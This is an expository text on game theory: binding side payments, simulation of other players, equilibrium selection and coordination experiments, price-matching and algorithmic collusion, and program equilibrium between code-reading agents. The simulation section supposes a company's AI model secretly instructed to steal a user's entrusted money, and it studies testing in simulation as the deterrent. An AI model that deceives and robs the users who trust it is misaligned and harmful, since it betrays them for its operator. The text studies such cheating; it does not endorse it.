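Some tools remove equilibria, including good ones. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, let players make binding promises to pay each other depending on the actions both later take. Each promise binds only the player who makes it and doesn't need the other's acceptance. Many economists would expect such promises to help. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who affect each other will reach an efficient outcome by contract if bargaining costs nothing.

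Jackson and Wilkie test this idea on two people who can each contribute to something that both enjoy. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3, but contributing costs the contributor 5. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing is at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other does, and both can end up with 2.

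But neither person wants to make that promise if the other makes it. Suppose the first person instead promises to pay the second 1.1 for every contribution, including the first person's own. Contributing now costs the first person an extra 1.1, so they won't do it. The second person's best reply is to contribute alone and collect the 1.1. The first person ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the second gets 0.1. The second person has the same incentive to switch promises, so the efficient promises don't hold, and every equilibrium of the game with promises is inefficient.

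In that example the base game had only a bad equilibrium to begin with. In another, the promises destroy a good one:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Play B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Play C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium and gives the highest total payoff. But the row player can promise to pay the column player 10 whenever the row player plays anything except B, and 0.1 if both play B. The row player is then sure to play B, so the column player does best by playing B too. The row player gets 2.9 and never has to pay the 10. The column player can do the same with C. According to Jackson and Wilkie, no equilibrium of the base game survives, and the players can only randomise over what to promise.

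Their general result lets designers calculate whether some equilibria of the base game survive. A player's *solo payoff* is what it could secure if it alone could make promises. In a two-player game, a base-game equilibrium in which neither player randomises survives if and only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In the table above, each player's solo payoff is 3, but the good equilibrium gives each only 2, so it does not survive.

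The same test can also eliminate a bad equilibrium. Suppose players A and B get 2 each if both choose the better of two options, 1 each if both choose the worse one, and nothing if they choose differently. A can promise to pay B 2 if B chooses the better option and A doesn't. B then always does best by choosing the better option, so A chooses it too and nobody pays anything. The solo payoffs are 2 each, so only the better equilibrium survives. Jackson and Wilkie find that promises come closer to producing efficient outcomes when there are three or more players.

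The promise to pay 10 is in effect an unconditional commitment, because it works by penalising the player's own alternatives. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, show this in a version of Chicken where the total payoff is highest when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. That outcome is an equilibrium, and it pays the first driver 1 and the second 2. If the first driver promises to pay 20 when that outcome occurs, going straight becomes its better choice whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve, so the first gets 2, the second gets 0, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Geffner and colleagues propose limiting promises to small steps, so that no single promise can change the game this much.

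Even someone outside the game can exploit binding promises. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) starts from a game whose only equilibrium gives both players 10. The row player has a second action that always gives it 1 less than the first. An outsider makes a binding promise to pay the row player 2 whenever it uses the second action, unless the row player pays the outsider 3. If the row player refuses, the promised 2 makes the second action more attractive than the first, the other player adjusts, and the row player ends up with 6. Paying the 3 leaves the row player with 7, so the outsider can collect the 3 without ever paying the 2.

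But the threat can backfire on the outsider. When Ramírez and colleagues simulated players using two standard learning rules, the row player learned to refuse, and the outsider lost 2. The row player still got only 6 instead of 10. If it could itself promise to pay the other player 2 for not adjusting, it would end up with 9, and the outsider would have no reason to make the offer. Ramírez and colleagues expect such schemes to spread more easily on blockchains, where smart contracts can make offers binding without a trusted third party.

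### Simulating the other player

Inspecting another player can also hurt one or both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other accurately and learn exactly what it will do. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

The main example shows the benefits of simulation. Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI assistant. If the assistant is honest, she and the company split a $50,000 profit. If the company has told it to steal, the company takes everything. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank. If she can spend $7,000 to test the assistant in simulation, a new equilibrium appears in which the company cheats only 7% of the time. Alice tests the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing.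 On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

The old equilibrium still exists here too. If the company cheats at least 72% of the time, a test has at most a 28% chance of finding an honest assistant, which would earn Alice $25,000. That chance is worth at most $7,000, so she does no better by testing than by walking away. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every old one.

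Other games turn out differently. In this one, the row player can simulate the column player for free:

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Play up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Play down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better by playing left, so the row player plays down and gets 2. If the row player simulates, it will reply to left with down and to right with up. The column player then prefers right, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and the row player gets only 1. Simulating leaves the row player worse off, like the manufacturer who lost money by seeing its rival's output.

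The old equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it requires the row player to choose not to simulate and so pass up free information. Even a slight reward for simulating eliminates this equilibrium. All this assumes that the row player always plays its best reply to what it learns. If it could commit to playing down whatever it saw, the column player would go back to playing left. The harm comes from giving a player information without letting it commit to ignoring that information.

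Simulation can leave both players worse off when their cooperation depends on a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. The first protects the profits with a four-letter password. The second could try to guess it, but a wrong guess leads to prison, so guessing isn't worth the risk. But if the second can easily simulate the first choosing a password, it can steal the money. The first foresees this and refuses to start the business. An agent that holds its owner's passwords or access keys has the same reason to avoid a platform where others can run its code.

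In some games, simulation removes equilibria, which can help or hurt the players. If a small subsidy ensures that one hunter in Stag Hunt always simulates the other, the hare equilibrium disappears, because the other hunter knows that the simulator will see a choice of stag and match it. In Chicken, the same subsidy lets the simulated driver go straight, knowing that the simulator will see this and swerve. This removes the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize and sometimes crash, but also the one the simulator would have preferred, in which the other driver swerves.

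Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to tell whether simulation will help, in the sense of adding an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every old one. But if the payoffs contain no special coincidences and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, finding all the equilibria is easy. So a designer who can write down the payoff table can usually check whether simulation will help.

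### How often losing an option helps

These examples show that a tool can do harm, but not how often. The simulation in *How often does taking away options help* gives a rough idea for one simple tool, removing an option. This usually helped the player who lost the option less than a third of the time and the other player about half the time. Payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and a removal counted as helping a player if it raised their average payoff across all Nash equilibria, including those in which players randomise.

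In Chicken, whether losing an option counts as a help or a harm depends heavily on averaging across the equilibria. A driver gets 1.5, 0.5 or 0.75 in the three equilibria, for an average of about 0.92. Compared with that average, losing the option to swerve counts as a help because it guarantees the driver 1.5, while losing the option to go straight counts as a harm because it leaves the driver with 0.5. But a driver who would have got 1.5 anyway gains nothing by losing the option to swerve.

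Losing an action helps a player most often when both players have many actions, such as six each, and seldom when only that player has many. The published results cover only games with at least three actions per player, so they exclude Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have only two. Players in the simulation also have no say in which action is deleted. A player with a commitment tool can choose which action to give up, or keep them all, so the figure of less than a third probably understates how often such a player could gain. The other player has no such choice, and about half the time it is no better off after the deletion.

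### Harm to outsiders

A tool can help all the players and still do harm, because the people who lose may not be in the game. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. At a price of p, shoppers buy 60 − p units in total. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 30, they sell 30 units between them and earn 450 each, the most they can earn together. But a shop that cuts its price to 29 would take every customer and earn 899, so the shops keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero.

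If both shops promise to match any lower price, then when one cuts its price to 29, the other's price falls automatically. They still split the customers and earn only 449.50 each, so neither gains by undercutting. According to Kalai and colleagues, such promises make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. The promises help the shops, just as the flexible lawyers help the spouses. But compared with a price of zero, shoppers lose 1,350 while the shops gain only 900. The remaining 450 of the shoppers' loss is the value of purchases that no longer happen.

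The economist Steven Salop pointed out in 1986 that price guarantees remove the incentive to undercut, as *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees* recounts. Most, but not all, evidence from real markets supports this. In May 2015, Shell introduced a price-matching guarantee in Germany for members of its loyalty scheme. In the following weeks, petrol stations began raising their prices by 3 cents around noon. *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the guarantee helped start this pattern. A station that kept its price low would win fewer customers from Shell, since some of them could now get the same price there.

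Many other things could have raised prices at the time, so Cabral and colleagues compared stations at different distances from a Shell station. Stations one standard deviation closer were 54% more likely to copy the midday increase. Distance to the other leading chain, Aral, which had no guarantee, had a weaker effect. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. One found that prices rose 6% after two American retailers introduced a guarantee, while another found that a British supermarket's promise to beat its rivals' prices led to lower prices.

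Price-matching guarantees can also intensify competition, so their net effect on prices depends on the market. In *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees* (2021), Mamadehussene estimated that net effect for car tyres. The guarantees raised prices by 1% to 8% overall, and by up to 10% for the most price-sensitive buyers, who tended to be the poorest.

Pricing software can have the same effect without any public promise. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) model two sellers who each choose a rule that sets their price in response to the other's. The rules react quickly, but the sellers can revise them only from time to time. In every equilibrium Lamba and Zhuk consider, both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

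That result assumes that a seller revising its rule looks only at the other's current rule. Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016) had similarly claimed, without this assumption, that pricing algorithms "inevitably lead to" collusion under certain conditions. Lamba and Zhuk respond in their *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (2026) that Salcedo's main result applies when sellers almost never revise their algorithms. If sellers revise them several times a year and can react to the whole history of rules, many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices. But Lamba and Zhuk find the strategies needed to sustain competition unrealistically complicated, and still expect algorithms to make collusion easier.

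Field evidence also suggests this. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), margins rose by 28% in German petrol markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change where a station had no local rival to collude with.

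## Estimate how often the players will fail to settle on the same outcome

The commitment folk theorem gives players many stable outcomes, but each is stable only if both players choose the devices that belong to it. In the construction by Kalai and colleagues, for example, a joint lottery goes ahead only if both players propose exactly the same one. They compare the problem to a real-estate office with a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts. A buyer and a seller can each sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the sale would benefit both, there are many equilibria, and Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the two would pick the same contract without talking. (They think it fairly likely if the two can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.)

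Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may aim for an equilibrium slightly better for itself. They say equilibrium selection is understudied, partly because popular benchmarks in AI research are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, all equilibrium strategies are equally good, so a player doesn't need to know which equilibrium its opponent is aiming for. Success in them is therefore little evidence that an agent can coordinate.

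### Three contracts instead of one

Suppose two owners face the Prisoner's Dilemma and a platform offers them a contract that fixes their agents' actions. If both sign, both agents cooperate and each owner gets 3. Otherwise both agents defect and each owner gets 1. Signing is weakly dominant, as hiring the flexible lawyer was in the divorce example, so the owners' choice is easy when the platform offers only one contract.

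Now suppose the platform adds two more contracts. Under "favour the first", the second owner's agent always cooperates, while the first owner's agent defects a third of the time. This gives the first owner an average payoff of 10/3 and the second an average of 2. "Favour the second" swaps the roles. If the owners sign different contracts, both agents defect.

| | Other signs "favour the first" | Other signs "equal" | Other signs "favour the second" |
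|---|---|---|---|
| Sign "favour the first" | 10/3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sign "equal" | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sign "favour the second" | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 10/3 |

It is an equilibrium for both owners to sign any one of the three. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise over all three, which we can find by looking at what each contract adds to the payoff of 1 that an owner gets anyway. For the first owner, the gains are 7/3, 2 and 1. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities that the second owner signs "favour the first", "equal" and "favour the second". The first owner will randomise only if all three contracts offer the same expected gain:

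(7/3)*a* = 2*b* = *c*

Since the probabilities add up to 1, *a* = 6/27, *b* = 7/27 and *c* = 14/27. The expected gain is 14/27, which makes the payoff 41/27, or about 1.52. The first owner's probabilities are the mirror image, so each owner signs the contract that favours them slightly more than half the time. The chance that they sign the same contract is

(14 × 6 + 7 × 7 + 6 × 14) / 27² = 217/729,

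or about 30%. In this equilibrium, two extra contracts that both owners prefer to no deal have cut the average payoff from 3 to 1.52.

Adding more contracts makes the players fail to settle on the same outcome more often. Suppose the platform adds two compromises between the equal contract and the lopsided ones, each worth 19/6 to one owner and 5/2 to the other.

| Contracts on offer | Chance of signing the same one | Average payoff |
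|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 18% | 1.33 |

In general, the expected gain is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of an owner's gains from the separate contracts. Each extra contract adds to that sum, so the expected gain shrinks and the payoff falls towards 1, which is what the owners would get without contracts.

This equilibrium is a poor forecast. If the platform withdrew the equal contract, the owners could randomise over the two lopsided ones, which would give them a 42% chance of matching and an average payoff of 1.70. The equilibrium therefore implies that the owners would be better off without the contract that most people would expect them to sign. It is also fragile, because an owner who comes to think the other even slightly more likely to sign the equal contract, and correspondingly less likely to sign either of the others, does best by signing the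 equal contract. So the 30% applies to owners who have no shared idea of which contract is the natural one, but real owners often do have one.

### Obvious choices and rival ideas of fairness

The equal contract is the obvious choice because it treats identical players identically and has the highest total payoff of the three. The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a *focal point*. Players can coordinate on it because each expects the other to notice it too.

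An owner doesn't need much confidence to go along with a focal point. Suppose the first owner expects the second to sign either the equal contract or the one that favours the second. The first owner then does better by signing the equal contract than by giving in, as long as the probability that the second signs it is above one third. Insisting on the contract that favours the first would gain nothing.

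Suppose a fraction *f* of owners sign the equal contract and the rest insist on the one that favours them. Two owners then match only if both sign the equal contract, which happens with probability *f*². If 90% sign it, 81% of pairs match and the average payoff is 2.62. If only half do, a quarter of pairs match and the average is 1.5, about the same as in the equilibrium with random choices. A designer who can estimate *f*, for example by asking owners which contract they would sign, can estimate the loss. Owners who insist have a reason to switch, because they always get 1, while those who sign the equal contract average 1 + 2*f*.

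The estimate is harder when the players differ, because they may then have different ideas of what is fair. Take the charitable funds from Conitzer and Oesterheld, which value a dollar spent on the climate at 2 units and a dollar spent on their own town's streets at 3. Suppose that one fund now has $15,000 and the other still has $10,000. If each spends everything on its own streets, they get 45,000 and 30,000 units. Here are two agreements that would improve on this for both:

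- Equal gifts: each gives $10,000 to the climate, and the richer fund spends its other $5,000 on its streets. They get 55,000 and 40,000, so each gains 10,000.
- Equal results: each gives everything it has to the climate, and both get 50,000.

Both agreements are fair in some sense, but the richer fund prefers equal gifts and the poorer one prefers equal results. If each submits a program that accepts only its preferred agreement, neither gives anything to the climate, even though both funds wanted a fair deal. The loss depends on whether the owners share an idea of fairness, which is least likely when they have different resources, needs or alternatives to a deal.

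A focal point can be unfair or no better than the alternatives, and sometimes a label is enough to create one. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives the example of two drivers. If they meet head-on, they are safe as long as both keep left or both keep right, so either convention will do. At an intersection, one must go while the other stops. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, they can do no better than each going at random half the time, which works in only half of their encounters. A traffic light solves the problem by showing them different colours. Two copies of the same program playing Chicken would also need something to tell them apart.

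### When everyone prefers the same outcome

Players may miscoordinate even when they agree about which equilibrium is best, because two criteria for selecting an equilibrium can conflict. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed both criteria in their 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player prefers it. In a symmetric game with two actions, an action is *risk-dominant* if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either one.

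In the Stag Hunt described earlier, the equilibrium in which both hunt stag is payoff-dominant. But against an opponent who chooses by coin toss, a stag hunter is equally likely to get 1 or −1.2, which averages −0.1. A hare hunter gets 0 for sure, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Their rule doesn't help with the three contracts, because none is better than another for both owners.

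Experiments with people show that payoff dominance isn't a reliable guide either. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a game that resembles a Stag Hunt with many hunters. As Crawford describes the design, each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating, and learned the group's lowest effort after every round. A student's payoff for the round was 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

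Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best when that level is 7. The students' first choices varied widely, but they converged on the worst equilibrium, and within ten rounds 72% of them were choosing 1.

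The players understood the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, which made 7 a weakly dominant choice, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. But within five rounds of the cost returning, 84% had dropped to an effort of 1.

Group size made a large difference. When the same students played in fixed pairs, with the original payoffs, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. The payoffs help explain why. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to pick one of those two numbers. Choosing 7 is better if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above 50%. The student therefore needs to be just over 50% confident that a single partner will choose 7, but about 95% confident in each of 14 others if they choose independently.

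But small numbers were not enough by themselves. When students changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend. Choosing a high effort now can encourage a partner to do the same later, but only if the pair stays together.

Players can also coordinate perfectly on a mediocre outcome. In related experiments, the same researchers rewarded students for a high median effort in the group and penalised them for choosing an effort far from that median. Almost every group settled on one effort within ten rounds, and the median in the first round determined which one. The payoffs at the equilibria ranged from $0.70 to $1.30 per round, so a low median in the first round could cost a group almost half of its possible earnings.

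A platform that requires all its agents to accept the same agreement resembles the large groups, while two agents making a deal resemble the pairs. The comparison isn't exact, because signing a contract is safer than choosing a high effort. A student who trusted the wrong people ended up worse off than one who chose an effort of 1, but an owner who signs the wrong contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets the same payoff as one who signs nothing. The students also all wanted the same equilibrium, while owners choosing among the three contracts do not.

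### Repeated games

Repeated games provide more evidence because they also have a folk theorem, which means they have many equilibria when the players are patient. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In most of the experiments, two people played together, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability that both knew. When a game ended, people started a new one, so they could gain experience.

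When the payoffs and the probability of continuing allowed a cooperative equilibrium, 49% of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game, compared with 14% when they did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that researchers should not assume players will cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium.

Risk dominance helps explain the difference. Suppose a player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Cooperating risks a payoff of 0 in the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the chance of another round must be at least one third for cooperation to be an equilibrium, as calculated earlier. But that chance must be at least one half for cooperation to be the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy.

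Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round for payoffs equivalent to these:

| Chance of another round | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experience helps players settle on the same outcome when the incentives clearly favour one kind of behaviour. When the chance of another round is 50%, the threshold at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, people remain evenly divided even in their fifteenth game. If they are paired at random, half of all pairs then begin with one person cooperating and the other defecting. Even when the chance of another round is 89.5%, this happens in 31% of pairs, although cooperating is then the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the other will cooperate until someone defects.

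Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two sets of experiments with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the first set, 86% of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh game, but in the second only about a third did. The main difference was the loss from cooperating with a defector, which was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation in the first set and three and a half times that gain in the second.

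Code reading removes this risk in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the copy-checking program never gets 0. An owner therefore needs hardly any confidence in the other to prefer that program to one that always defects. Owners with code reading would probably fall back on mutual defection out of caution less often than people did in the laboratory. The laboratory results are less useful for estimating how often two owners who both want to cooperate would submit programs that don't match. Programs that check for exact copies have to match in every detail, while two people in the laboratory can both cooperate in the first round even if they plan to respond differently to a later defection.

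### Recognising one's own kind

So far, the players have had to guess what others will choose. But owners may also copy successful agents, so that an agent mostly meets others like itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, theorists initially hoped that evolutionary models might solve equilibrium selection.

Players who copy successful strategies do not always reach the best equilibrium. In a simplified version of the effort game that Crawford analyses, low effort always gives a payoff of 1, while high effort gives 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. If the whole population plays together, one person switching to low effort cuts the payoff from high effort to 0, so the population ends up at low effort. If people meet in random pairs, high effort spreads only once more than half of them choose it.

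A population stuck in an inefficient equilibrium can escape it if some players can recognize each other. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) adds to such a population a few mutants who can identify each other by a costless signal, a "secret handshake". In Stag Hunt, the mutants hunt hare when they meet non-mutants, so they do no worse than the rest of the population. When they meet each other, they hunt stag and get 1 instead of 0, so they earn more on average and spread.

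In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a handshake that anyone can copy helps only for a while. Mutants who give the signal cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. This works until a new mutant gives the signal and then defects, getting a payoff of 4 from each cooperator it meets, and cooperation collapses. Robson argues that cooperation eventually becomes inevitable when the players repeat the game. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, a follow-up on the repeated game, reached a weaker conclusion for signals that lower the sender's payoff. As mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

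Reading code makes the handshake much harder to fake. Two programs with the same text follow the same instructions, so a program can't pass as a copy and then behave differently, provided the text it shows is the text that runs. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) analyses populations with this kind of recognition. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and one player at a time reconsiders its strategy. That player usually adopts the most successful strategy already in use, occasionally copies someone at random, and very rarely tries something new. New strategies are so rare that the whole population is more likely to switch strategies through random copying than a single player is to invent one.

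If players can tell with certainty whether an opponent uses the same strategy, the population spends almost all its time in an efficient state. The successful strategy takes the best joint action when the opponent uses the same strategy, and otherwise maximizes its own payoff relative to the opponent's. The copy-checking program does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This is good evidence that recognizing copies can move a population away from unconditional defection. Programs that always defect get 1 from everyone, so programs that cooperate with their copies do better as soon as any of them meet. It is harder to replace another program that also checks for copies. Suppose everyone uses a program that cooperates half the time with copies and otherwise defects, which gives each owner 2. A new program that always cooperates with copies gets 3 when it meets a copy of itself but 1 when it meets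 an old program. If its share of the population is *s*, it averages 1 + 2*s*, while the old program averages 2 − *s*. The new program does better only if *s* is above one third, so in a population of 90, more than 30 owners would have to switch.

In the model, random copying eventually produces such a shift, and the reverse is less likely because it would require two thirds of the population. But the shift can take a very long time, so an early convention may last even if everyone would prefer another. Evolution also doesn't favor either of two programs that differ only in irrelevant details. Levine and Pesendorfer find that the population usually settles on one version but occasionally moves to the other, and the two versions punish each other during the transition.

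Recognition also has to be accurate. Levine and Pesendorfer consider players who receive a noisy signal of whether the opponent is the same or different. In the long run, players respond to the signal as if half the population used a different strategy, even when nobody does. We can apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Let *q* be the probability that the signal is correct. After a signal of "same", the benefit to the other player counts positively with weight *q* and negatively with weight 1 − *q*, because helping a rival strategy helps it spread. Players therefore cooperate only if

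3(2*q* − 1) > 1,

which requires *q* to be above two thirds. With 90% accuracy, copies cooperate 90% of the time and average 2.8. With 60% accuracy, they always defect and get 1.

Poor recognition can be worse than none if the players can hurt each other. Suppose each player can also give up 0.2 to reduce the opponent's payoff by 2. At 60% accuracy, players defect after a signal of "same" and attack after a signal of "different". Since 40% of signals between copies are wrong, copies often attack each other, and each player averages 0.12, compared with 1 if nobody could recognise anyone. Levine and Pesendorfer give a trading example with the same pattern. They also show that cooperation ends if even one strategy can pass as any other. The undetectable deviations of Duclaux and colleagues, described earlier, have a similar effect.

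All these results concern a single population of players in the same position. Levine and Pesendorfer assume that no unequal outcome is better for both players than the best equal one, and they suggest a public coin toss to assign roles when the roles differ. A market with separate populations of buyers and sellers doesn't fit this single-population setup. If the buyers and sellers choose among the three contracts, copying success could lead them to any of them. Once almost everyone signs the contract that favours buyers, a seller who signs a different one gets 1 instead of 2. The two sides would then rarely fail to agree, but sellers would keep getting the worse deal.

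## Check whether programs written by different people cooperate with each other

Two owners who both want to cooperate can still submit programs that defect against each other. The copy-checking program shows how little it takes. Suppose two owners write it independently, and each chooses a letter to stand for the other program's text:

- Version A: if x is identical to this program, cooperate; otherwise defect.
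- Version B: if y is identical to this program, cooperate; otherwise defect.

The two versions express the same rule and differ by one character. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of either version cooperate and each owner gets 3, but when A plays B, both defect and each owner gets 1. If owners chose at random among ten equally natural ways of writing the rule, only one pair in ten would match, and the average payoff would be 1.2.

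Owners who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who has designed several alternatives to the copy-checker, says that the difficulty arises when people write their programs separately, perhaps at different times, and especially when the programs do something more complicated than play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An owner could give the program a list of other texts to cooperate with, but this helps only if the other owner makes a matching change. Adding B to A's list changes A's text, and B still defects against anything that isn't B. The two owners therefore still have to coordinate in advance. To avoid this, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) looks for a program that can determine whether to cooperate with another program without such a list.

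### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

Their simplest program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. This is possible because a program's text can be turned into a number. A claim about what the program does then becomes a claim about numbers, which may be provable from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. As long as only true statements can be proved from those axioms, the program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never gets 0.

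The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, but the other will cooperate only if it finds a proof about the first, and so on without end. It seems that both searches must fail and both programs defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted defection.

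In fact both programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that, for some statement P, the axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, they can then prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If P has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
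2. Anyone can establish step 1 by reading the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove P.
4. Both programs find this proof, and both cooperate.

Step 3 is surprising, but the reasoning behind it is short. It uses a sentence S that reads "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". (Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Together, these two proofs give a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find it and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so we have proved S. S therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate.

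The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because nothing in these programs' code makes them defect when they find a proof of defection. They cooperate if they find a proof of cooperation, and defect only if they don't find one.

None of the steps requires the two programs' code to match. According to Barasz and colleagues, two such programs cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different axioms. Critch and colleagues suggest that companies could do something similar. Suppose each of two companies has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and each has inspected the other closely enough to confirm that it has this policy. A signed document predicting that both will cooperate would then be self-fulfilling, so no one would have to enforce it as a contract.

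Real programs can't search forever, so Löb's original theorem doesn't quite apply to them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for proofs of limited length. Two programs that only search for proofs up to a fixed number of characters still cooperate if that limit is large enough, but both defect if it is too small. Two quite different programs also cooperate under a large enough limit, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

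Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the programs can try likely proofs first. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs start with the proof that such programs cooperate, they will finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

The more serious obstacle is code that is too complex to analyse. If the other program would cooperate but the proof-based program can't prove it, the proof-based program defects and the other program's owner gets 0. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Proof-based programs are therefore a poor fit for agents that run on language models, unless a short, readable program makes the final decision.

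### Cooperating on the basis of a simulation

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. If two programs do only this, they never finish, because each run of one starts a run of the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, the program runs the other one to see how it would act against this one, and copies that action.

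When two of these programs are paired, they start a chain in which each program either cooperates immediately, with a 5% chance, or runs the next program and copies what it does. The chain is 20 programs long on average and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that, so both of the original programs always cooperate.

To see why exploiting this program doesn't pay, suppose the other owner submits one that cooperates with probability *p*. The simulation-based program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff is 1 if it defects, plus 3 if the other player cooperates. The other owner can therefore expect

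(1 − *p*) + 3(0.05 + 0.95*p*) = 1.15 + 1.85*p*.

This rises with *p*, so the other owner does best by always cooperating, which earns 3, compared with 1.15 for always defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply as long as the probability of the random exit is below two thirds.

Because of the random exit, the simulation-based program's owner gets 0 one time in 20 against a program that always defects, and so averages 0.95 instead of 1. Lowering the exit probability to 1% reduces this loss to 0.01 but makes the average chain 100 programs long.

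The program also responds mildly to small departures from cooperation. If the other program cooperates only 95% of the time, both owners still get about 2.9. The basic proof-based program would defect, because it couldn't prove that the other was certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a more flexible version that looks for a proof that the other cooperates with at least a given probability, such as 95%. If it finds one, it cooperates with that probability itself. When two copies of it play each other, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

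Oesterheld compares the simulation-based program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Here the players meet only once, so the simulation takes the place of the previous round. The program has to run the other program but doesn't have to analyze its code, so it can also play against neural networks.

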